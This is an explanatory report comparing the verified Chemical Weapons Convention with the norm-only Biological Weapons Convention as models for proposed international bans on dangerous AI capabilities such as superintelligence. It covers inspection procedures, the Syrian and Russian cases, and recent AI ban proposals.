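# Verified bans and norm-only bans as models for prohibiting dangerous AI capabilities

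## The two treaties and the AI capabilities people propose to ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are international treaties that each outlaw a whole class of weapon. They have nearly the same members and very similar prohibitions, but they differ in how they handle compliance. CWC members declare their relevant chemicals and plants and let international inspectors check them, while BWC members promise to comply and mostly trust one another to do so. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and a few legislators have proposed bans on certain AI capabilities, especially AI that far exceeds human ability. The question here is which treaty, if either, is a suitable model for a ban on dangerous AI capabilities.

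States began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) on 13 January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. Parties agree never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they already have. NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, counts 193 parties, one state that has signed without ratifying (Israel) and three that have not signed (Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan). The treaty has its own agency in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Parties must declare any weapons and weapons plants to the agency. According to the think tank FDD (2021), they must also make a yearly declaration of the sensitive chemicals on the treaty's lists, which the agency can check on site.

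The BWC is older and much shorter. States began signing it on 10 April 1972, and it entered into force on 26 March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Its fifteen articles forbid parties to develop, produce, acquire, transfer or stockpile biological and toxin weapons. The text does not itself ban their use. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* explains that the treaty reaffirms the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which does ban use, and leaves defensive research lawful. The treaty has 189 parties and four signatories, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, the treaty page of the UN disarmament office (UNODA).

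The BWC has no counterpart to the OPCW and no inspectors. A party that suspects another can consult it under Article V or ask the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI (United Nations, 2025). Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into itself. A working group of the parties has spent four years on ways to strengthen the treaty, and CBW Events (2026) lists its next session for 7–11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027.

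### Binding and verified are separate questions

People who discuss bans often run two questions together. Does international law oblige a state to comply? And have the parties agreed on a way for others to check that it does? The answers can come apart in either direction:

| | Agreed way to check compliance | No agreed way to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Legally binding** | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
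| **Not legally binding** | 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | Trump–Xi understanding on military AI, November 2026 |

The Iran deal is the least familiar combination. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, went in to check them. But the US government treated the deal as a set of political commitments, so when it walked out in 2018 it had no treaty to withdraw from. (The example is not perfectly clean. The Security Council endorsed the deal in a resolution, and lawyers disagree about how much of it became binding that way.)

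Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television after the two men met in China, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither side put it in any written statement after the talks. Unlike the CWC, it is not legally enforceable and has no provision for inspections.

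A *verified ban* is a prohibition whose parties accept procedures, such as declarations and inspections, by which others can check compliance. A *norm-only ban* has no such agreed procedure and relies on law, stigma and whatever its members choose to disclose. A norm-only ban can still be legally binding. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is an example, and a party that grows anthrax for a warhead breaks international law as surely as one that fills shells with sarin. But the BWC gives nobody the right to inspect, which is how the Soviet Union could join it and still run an enormous secret weapons programme.

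Violations of an unverified ban can still be detected, because governments spy on each other whatever treaties they have signed. But a state that learns of a violation through its own spies has to convince other states that it happened, and an agreed verification procedure is partly meant to avoid that problem.

### The AI terms

An AI *model* is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called *weights*. *Training* sets the weights. The program makes predictions about huge amounts of text, images or code, or attempts tasks, and an algorithm adjusts the weights according to how well the program did. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. A developer may keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish it as *open weights* for anyone to download. The developer cannot recall copies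 that others have already made.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, roughly single additions or multiplications). A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply six by the number of weights and by the number of word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

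An *AI chip*, such as Nvidia's H200, is a processor built to do this arithmetic quickly. It is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it reaches 40% of that speed, one chip would need around 475 years for the training run just described, and 10,000 chips together would need about seventeen days. A run this large needs thousands of chips to finish in a practical time, which is why many plans for checking an AI ban start by counting chips.

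*Inference* means running a trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program. The same chips can do both training and inference, so an outsider cannot tell from the building which one a busy data centre is being used for.

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable models of its day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, for example whether it can break into a simulated computer network or solve laboratory problems that a weapons maker would face. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, because someone with better prompts or tools may get it to succeed.

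### The proposed bans

The most sweeping proposal is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially every kind of thinking. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 700 people signed on the first day, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the total above 50,000. The operative text is a single sentence that sets out the aim and leaves the other terms to whoever writes the treaty.

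*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, built around a limit on computing resources. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its fifteen articles include limits on training compute, tracking of AI chips and restrictions on research.

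The CWC and the BWC ban things that states had already made, whereas superintelligence does not exist and nobody knows how much further progress would produce it. Article I of the MIRI draft therefore forbids both superintelligence and any activity that materially advances toward it. A second draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, states that its writers are not versed in international law and that it is meant as an illustration. Its *Article II* defines superintelligence as any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

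In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to twenty years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets a far lower threshold than the treaties do. Its definition covers any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so, and a strict regulator might apply it to AI well short of anything that could destroy humanity. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements, but it contains none. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to bring the bill back when the new Congress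 meets in January 2027.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members without government support very rarely become law. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government will not back this one but has not ruled out narrower measures.

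On 22 September 2025, a group of civil society organisations launched a broader proposal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, at the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW. They want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on specific things that AI must never do, or that people must never do with it. The organisers give examples, including AI control of nuclear launches and systems that replicate themselves without human authorisation, but don't endorse a particular list.

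The red lines campaign is asking for a verified ban, but it has no treaty text. It says any future treaty needs auditable verification and an independent oversight body, perhaps modeled on the IAEA. It also cites the CWC as a precedent, under which all declared chemical weapons, more than 72,000 tonnes, have been destroyed. That total excludes any weapons that states did not declare.

One of its examples would prohibit deploying AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction, and another would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. The organisers would forbid both developing and deploying self-replicating systems, but their wording on weapons and cyberattacks covers only deployment and release. A company could therefore train a model that helps develop nerve agents and keep it on its own servers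 without breaking the rule, whereas the CWC prohibits its parties from developing the nerve agents themselves. The narrower rule is probably easier to check because public releases are visible, but it would do little about a government that wanted such a model for its own use.

The remaining proposal concerns automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If each generation speeds up work on the next (recursive self-improvement), progress could become too fast for anyone to supervise. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 signatures a few days later. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories want the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down in case that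 becomes necessary. The letter does not call for a ban, though people often group it with proposals that do.

One signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November 2026. In an outline for US legislation, he suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor, and giving the government power to block models that testers judge unsafe. He still calls a pause or a stop "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* collected the replies. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argued that judging models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Of the replies, theirs is the hardest to reconcile with a ban defined by capability.

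Neither the letter nor Amodei's outline puts its proposal for automated research into treaty text. The MIRI draft does include research restrictions, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from that draft to work out how inspectors might enforce them. The paper deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should forbid.

Governments have moved more slowly than the campaigners hoped. Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that the United States and China have begun a dialogue on AI, under which they expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models and have agreed to set up a direct line for reporting serious incidents. Neither measure prohibits anything. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported, and as long as he holds to that, the country looks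 unlikely to sign either kind of treaty.

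## How the Chemical Weapons Convention checks compliance

The CWC bans far more than its inspectors routinely check. The ban covers any poisonous chemical intended for use as a weapon, including ones not yet invented. Routine inspections cover plants that governments have declared because of the chemicals made or used there, usually in amounts measured in tonnes. A separate procedure lets one member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has used it.

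### A ban on purposes

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient for making one), as a chemical weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This rule is called the *general purpose criterion*. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, defence against chemical attack, and police work such as riot control. A waterworks can therefore keep tonnes of chlorine to purify drinking water, but an air force that drops the same chlorine on a village has used a chemical weapon. Because the quantity must also fit the purpose, a government that held 500 tonnes of sarin and claimed to need it for testing gas masks would be in violation, even if it had no shells to put the sarin in.

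Police may use CS, a common tear gas, against rioters, but Article I forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. According to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the agency's technical visits to Ukraine confirmed CS in several battlefield samples.

The criterion also covers poisons that are not on any of the treaty's lists. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, an unlisted toxin that comes from a South American frog and can also be synthesised. The OPCW's Director-General replied that neither its absence from the lists nor its source made any difference, because any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon.

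By itself, the criterion would be very hard to check. An inspector can measure how much chlorine is in a tank but not what the owner plans to do with it. So the treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called *schedules*, which determine what members must declare and which plants inspectors visit. They don't limit the ban. (The MIRI draft treaty on superintelligence pairs a broad prohibition with measurable limits on training compute in much the same way.)

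### What members must declare

The schedules sort chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much ordinary industry needs them. Schedule 1 lists chemical weapons and a few close precursors with almost no other use. Schedule 2 chemicals have modest commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in huge amounts. A fourth category covers plants that make large quantities of unscheduled *discrete organic chemicals*, a term that includes roughly any distinct carbon compound.

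| Category | Examples | Plant must declare above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, sulphur mustard, ricin | 100 g for most research | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
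| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Many solvents, dyes and drug ingredients | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The convention also limits each member to a total of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, which it may hold only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* adds that a member may export them only to another member, which may not pass them on to a third country.

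Whether a company has to declare a chemical depends on what it does with the chemical as well as on the amount. In the US, *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* requires plants to declare Schedule 1 and Schedule 3 chemicals if they produce them, and Schedule 2 chemicals if they produce, process or consume them. For example, a factory that buys thiodiglycol to make ink has to declare it, but a factory that buys phosgene to make plastics doesn't have to declare the phosgene.

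### Following one chemical

Thiodiglycol is a dual-use chemical, meaning that it has both permitted and prohibited uses. It is a solvent for inks and dyes and a direct precursor of sulphur mustard, a blister agent used in the First World War. An imaginary ink company, for example, uses 40 tonnes of it a year.

Thiodiglycol is in part B of Schedule 2, where the higher thresholds apply. A site must make a declaration if it produced, processed or consumed more than one tonne in any of the previous three calendar years, or expects to do so in the next one, according to guidance from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. The ink company is well over that threshold, so it reports to its own country's national authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW. In Britain this office is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, according to the department's *Annual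 Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

The government then declares the site to the OPCW twice a year. By the end of March it reports the plant's activity in the previous year, and by early November it reports the activity expected in the next. The declarations give the site's name, owner and location, the tonnage, and the purpose of the work.

Governments also report their imports and exports of the chemical, so the OPCW can compare the two sides of each trade. If one country reports selling 41 tonnes to another and the buyer reports receiving 30, someone has to explain the 11-tonne difference. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) includes guidance on resolving these discrepancies. Many are presumably clerical errors, but some can reveal a quantity that one government left out.

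At 40 tonnes, the company is also above the 10-tonne threshold for a *routine inspection*, which checks that a site's declaration is correct. The OPCW gives the government at least 48 hours' notice. Its inspectors can stay for up to 96 hours and can't make more than two routine visits to the same site in a year. Chemical companies helped negotiators work out these procedures, partly to protect their trade secrets.

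On site, the inspectors compare the declared tonnage with the company's records and look for signs that anyone has diverted thiodiglycol. Suppose the company started the year with 5 tonnes, bought 41 and finished with 6. It should have used 40 tonnes. If a tenth of its ink is thiodiglycol, it should have made about 400 tonnes of ink, which the inspectors can check against production and sales records. If the company could show only 300 tonnes of ink, it would have to account for the other 10 tonnes of thiodiglycol.

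The inspectors also check that the plant is not making any Schedule 1 chemical. They can follow the pipes from the storage tanks to the reaction vessels, look at the waste treatment equipment, and take samples for analysis. Before leaving, they go over their preliminary findings with the government's representatives in a meeting that must finish within 24 hours of the end of the inspection. They have 10 days to write a factual report, and the government can attach its comments. The Director-General must receive the report within 30 days of the inspection.

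A clean report is good evidence that this plant used its 40 tonnes for ink. A smaller competitor that used 9 tonnes would also have declared its site but would not have faced a routine Schedule 2 inspection. The negotiators accepted gaps like this so that inspectors would not have to visit every small user of a common chemical.

### Plants that make unlisted chemicals

Most routine inspections go to the fourth category in the table, plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals. Many of these plants can switch products, so equipment that makes a pesticide ingredient might later be able to make a more dangerous chemical. The declaration threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine because the classic nerve and blister agents contain one or more of those elements.

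The category is broad, but it excludes some chemicals, including pure hydrocarbons and explosives, according to guidance from NACWC. Inspections are lighter than those for Schedule 2. The government gets at least 120 hours' notice, and inspectors have only 24 hours on site. They mainly check that the plant matches its declaration and has no undeclared scheduled chemicals, especially from Schedule 1.

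### Challenge inspections

These checks depend on a government declaring the plant. A member that suspects a violation can also request a *challenge inspection* of any site, declared or not. The rules are in the treaty's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and its annex on verification.

The suspicious state can start with a question. If it asks the other state for clarification, directly or through the OPCW's Executive Council, an answer is due within 10 days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, it can ask for more, and the Council can have a group of experts examine the evidence. The treaty encourages members to try this first but does not require it. A challenge inspection itself goes like this:

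1. The accusing state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. It has to name the site and the suspected violation, and provide the information that led to its suspicion. The Director-General checks that the request has everything it needs.
2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, three-quarters of all its members must vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the decision. If the vote fails, or nobody calls one, the inspection goes ahead.
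3. The Director-General notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive at its border or airport.
4. The two sides settle the perimeter of the site. Under the annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the line that the accuser requests must run at least 10 metres outside any building and must not cut through an existing security fence. The accused state can propose a different line, but it must let the inspectors inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. While they wait at the site, they can monitor vehicles leaving it.
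5. The inspectors have up to 84 hours for the inspection, or longer if the accused state agrees.
6. The inspectors report the facts they found and how much access and cooperation they received. Every member gets the final report. The Council then considers whether there was a violation and whether the accuser abused its right to ask. If it did, the Council can consider making it pay some of the cost.

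The voting rule in the second step makes an inspection very hard to block. Unless 31 of the Council's 41 members vote to stop it, the accused state must let the inspectors in. Under the BWC, complaints go to the UN Security Council, where a single permanent member can veto an investigation.

The process is less impressive for its speed, since a government could have five days (12 hours' notice plus 108 hours) between hearing of the request and letting inspectors in. That is probably enough time to move a few drums or burn some papers, but hiding a factory would be much harder. Exit monitoring is meant to make the drums harder to move.

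Inside the perimeter, the inspectors work under *managed access*, rules that let the accused state protect secrets while showing them enough to judge compliance. The state can cover equipment, log off computers and put away documents that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can also ask the inspectors to enter only a random selection of rooms, which they choose, or to test samples only for particular chemicals. If it refuses full access, it has to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance another way. The final report records how much the state cooperated.

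No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The usual explanations are that an accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources and that the accused might retaliate by requesting an inspection in return. A search that found nothing would also embarrass the accuser and make a guilty state look innocent. The longer the procedure goes unused, the more hostile a first request would seem. The OPCW still plans for one, and the Executive Council's agenda for July 2025 included a report on the organization's readiness (OPCW, 2025).

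The agency can't make up for the members' reluctance. In the same 2026 statement, the Director-General told the Council that allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan were a serious concern, but that he had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action and had no authority to act on his own initiative. The treaty therefore gives inspectors a legal means of entering almost any building in a member state, but only if another government starts the process.

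### The size of the operation

The OPCW reported that its inspectors carried out 200 routine industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. They inspected 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 facilities, 10 Schedule 3 facilities and 130 plants making unscheduled chemicals. The agency planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but the Director-General warned that travel costs and worsening security might prevent it from completing the 2026 programme. It had at least 53 inspectors over the winter of 2025–26, based on the number who took training courses.

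A verified ban needs members who keep paying for it long after they have signed. The agency that checks compliance with the Convention has an annual budget of about $91 million, which is small for a worldwide organisation, but it still has trouble collecting the money. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* reported in November 2026 that a quarter of the year's budget had not arrived, largely because the United States had not paid its full share. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said the agency had used up an €8 million reserve and would pause operational activities in December.

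The treaty's biggest success is that members destroyed the 72,000 tonnes of weapons they had declared, finishing in July 2023, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023). Some older weapons remain, including chemical munitions that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. By the end of January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items, with the OPCW verifying the work.

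### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration is *correct* if everything in it is true, and *complete* if it includes everything it should. To test correctness, inspectors visit the declared sites and compare what they find with what the government declared. To test completeness, they have to look for undeclared sites, potentially across a whole country. They can prove a declaration incomplete by finding one hidden bomb, but they can't prove it complete, however many empty warehouses they search.

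The visit to the ink company was almost entirely a test of correctness. Inspectors could find an undeclared chemical inside the plant, but not a second plant that the government had kept secret. Trade records help a little with completeness, and challenge inspections were supposed to help much more. In practice, governments have relied on their own intelligence, and some of the most important discoveries have come only after a regime fell.

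Syria joined the treaty in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack in Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, and under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals removed from Syria in 2014 have been destroyed, along with all 27 facilities.

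But the declaration was incomplete, and the OPCW suspected this from early on. Since 2014 its staff have identified 26 issues with Syria's account and resolved only seven. The others involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared. Russia argued at a 2023 Security Council meeting that Syria had fully met its obligations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*.

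Meanwhile, Bashar al-Assad's government kept using chemical weapons, including sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the chemical weapons it still had and resolve the gaps in its declaration. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights, including its vote. Despite this penalty, Syria still didn't account for the missing weapons.

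The hidden weapons began to turn up only after Assad fell in December 2024 and a new government invited the inspectors in. In May 2026, the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak and Demir, 2026) reports Syria's count as 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions. A UN official told the Security Council that the rockets were the same type as those used in the Ghouta attack, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). Syria's foreign minister said that in June the country added a production facility, two storage facilities and the munitions to its declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

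In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, which were empty casings according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. The finds so far are a much smaller threat than the 1,300 tonnes that Syria gave up a decade earlier. But besides the 26 locations Syria had declared, the OPCW has information on more than 100 others that may have been part of the programme, and by May 2026 inspectors had visited a little over 20 of them.

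Even a cooperative government cannot guarantee a complete account. Former weapons experts had told the OPCW of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the agency asked Syria to leave them in place. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had been removed a month earlier and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard, where the inspectors found parts that might have come from them. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he doesn't believe there will ever be a "100-percent accurate declaration".

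Libya's 2004 declaration of its chemical weapons was also incomplete, though on a smaller scale. The government that replaced Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 disclosed more weapons that he had kept back.

Russia's government has not fallen, and much less is known about what it has hidden. In September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, a former Russian spy and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet chemists. The attack led to the death of a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* blames Russia for the Salisbury attack and for the Novichok poisoning of Navalny in 2020. Russia denies both and has never declared a Novichok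 programme. If the British account is right, Russia destroyed its declared stockpile but did not declare all of its nerve agent work.

Routine inspections had little chance of finding that work. The Novichoks were not on the schedules in 2018 (members added them the following year), and an assassin needs only a tiny amount, which a small laboratory can make. Britain could have requested a challenge inspection, but it would have had to name a site in Russia and hope that the evidence was still there. Instead, it asked the OPCW to test samples from Salisbury. The agency's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not establish where it had been made.

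## How the Biological Weapons Convention works without inspectors

The BWC bans weapons by their purpose, as the CWC does, but its members never agreed on lists of agents, thresholds or an agency to receive declarations. They rely on national laws, asking each other questions, complaints to the UN Security Council, and yearly forms that members can ignore without penalty.

### What the articles require

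Article I covers microbes, other biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. This is the general purpose criterion again. It extends to pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, as CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out. A company can grow anthrax bacteria to make a livestock vaccine, but a government that loads the same bacteria into bombs has broken the treaty.

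The treaty has no equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals, and a government with a freezer full of plague samples can claim to need them for defensive research. Members also disagree about what counts as a biological agent. After Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the treaty doesn't cover insects, according to *The INTENT Framework* by Bijl, Cürük and Ding.

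Under Article IV, each member must take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent these activities on its own territory. In practice that means criminal law, laboratory licensing and export controls, but the treaty sets no minimum standard. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, separately requires every UN member to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state actors, and to report on how it does so. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a 2026 paper by Smith, Brockmann and Bromley from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, reports that 185 of 193 states have filed the first report, but only 124 have sent further information and only 38 have submitted an action plan. These laws may well stop a rogue scientist, but they are much less use against a government because it would have to police itself.

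Article V obliges members to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. A member that suspects another government can call a meeting of all the members and put its questions there, but the accused state doesn't have to let anyone in. Under Article VI, the member can take its evidence to the Security Council. Members have promised to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens, but it has never opened one. Governments have mostly used the two articles to accuse their rivals in public.

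### The yearly forms

Since 1987, members have exchanged information through *confidence-building measures*, a set of forms due each April. Each member lists its highest-containment laboratories, vaccine factories and relevant laws, and describes its biological defence research and its policy on publishing research. It also reports unusual outbreaks of disease and any offensive or defensive programmes it has had since 1946.

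Participation is rising but is still far from complete. CBW Events (2025) counted 117 returns for 2025 by December, or about 62% of the 189 members. It was the sixth record year in a row. Between 2020 and mid-2025, 60 members filed every year, 76 filed in some years and 53 filed nothing. Of those 53, 35 had never filed a return.

These figures do not measure compliance with the convention. Smith and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to a lack of staff and continuity. In many countries one official has to collect information from the ministries of health, agriculture, defence and science, and the reports may stop when that official leaves. The Soviet Union filed forms in the late 1980s while running a vast secret weapons programme. Whether a country files a form is therefore weak evidence of whether it complies, because nobody visits the laboratories to check that the form is correct and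 complete.

The forms go to the treaty's Implementation Support Unit in Geneva. Members created it in 2006 with three full-time staff and added a fourth post for 2023 to 2027. The unit organises meetings, helps members with their forms and circulates them, but it has no authority to judge whether they are true. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would raise the number of staff to seven, still far fewer than the OPCW has. In February 2026, delegates approved the paragraph on expanding the unit but left the numbers blank, CBW Events (2026) reported.

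### Investigating an attack

The only standing international procedure for investigating a biological attack is outside the BWC. Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons, under a mechanism the General Assembly set up in 1987. The Secretary-General can act without the Security Council, so no permanent member can veto the investigation. Governments nominate experts and laboratories in advance, and the Secretary-General draws a team from that list. The team still needs a country's permission to enter.

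Investigators used the mechanism in Iran and Iraq in the 1980s and in Syria in 2013, each time over chemical weapons. They have not yet used it in a biological case.

Investigating a suspected attack is a much narrower job than checking that a country has no biological weapons. Suppose people in one town fall ill with plague a few days after a strange aircraft flew over. The investigators know where to go and roughly when the attack would have happened. They can examine patients, take samples, interview witnesses and compare the strain with those that circulate locally. They are trying to answer one question, whether the outbreak was deliberate, though they might not succeed because plague also breaks out naturally.

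To verify that a country has no biological weapons, inspectors would have to account for every laboratory, vaccine plant and military base. An investigation of use also comes too late to protect the victims, and even a clear finding that an attack took place may not establish who carried it out. So the Secretary-General's mechanism helps to enforce the Geneva Protocol's ban on use, but it is a poor substitute for checking compliance with the BWC's ban on development and stockpiling.

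### The protocol that failed

In the 1990s, members tried to give the treaty its own inspectors. A group of government experts first studied whether verification was technically possible, and in 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) had separate coordinators for definitions and for two subjects that delegates still argue about: measures to promote compliance, and Article X, which promises members access to biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

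By spring 2001 the chairman had a compromise text of around 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biological defence programmes, highest-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other facilities. A new agency would have visited a random selection of declared sites and followed up on unclear declarations. A member could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or facility, much as a CWC member can request a challenge inspection.

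The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001 and said no redrafting would fix it. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would neither catch nor deter a determined cheat. He also said that visits would risk exposing American biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information, and that the protocol could weaken export controls.

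The first objection has some force. Inspectors at the imaginary ink company could compare the tonnes of thiodiglycol bought with the tonnes used, but bacteria multiply, so a laboratory can account for every vial and still grow a new batch from one of them. A facility that has made a weapons agent can also clean its equipment and return to making vaccine. Supporters of the protocol replied that it didn't need to catch every violation, because a government would find it harder to run a weapons programme in a declared plant if foreign inspectors might visit and ask what the fermenters were for. The American complaints about secrets and weakness were also in tension, because limits that protect an honest company's secrets make it easier for a cheat to hide violations. It isn't obvious that any text could have made inspections both less intrusive and more effective, as the United States wanted.

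### The working group and its last session

Members returned to verification in earnest only in December 2022, when their five-yearly review conference set up the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention. The group covers seven topics, including verification, confidence-building measures and peaceful cooperation, and it works by consensus, so a single member can block the result. Members hoped it would finish before the end of 2025, but the December session closed without a final report, according to CBW Events (2025), and the group carried on into 2026.

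The proposals are more modest than the protocol was. The chairman's draft of October 2025 would create an advisory mechanism on science and technology, another mechanism for peaceful cooperation, and a second working group on compliance and verification. That group would examine mandatory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, ways to investigate allegations quickly, and a possible new agency. It would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. If members adopt the whole package, they will have agreed to continue discussing verification but not to create an inspectorate.

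Delegates have struggled to settle even the terms of those talks. In February 2026 they agreed that the second group should exist but argued about whether its measures might be "legally-binding". Some said that an effective verification system had to be. The United States wanted the talks to cover only Article I (the ban itself) and Article II (the duty to destroy existing weapons). Many others wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X. Including it would presumably let a country complain that a rival had violated the treaty by refusing it an export licence, which helps explain why exporting countries resist.

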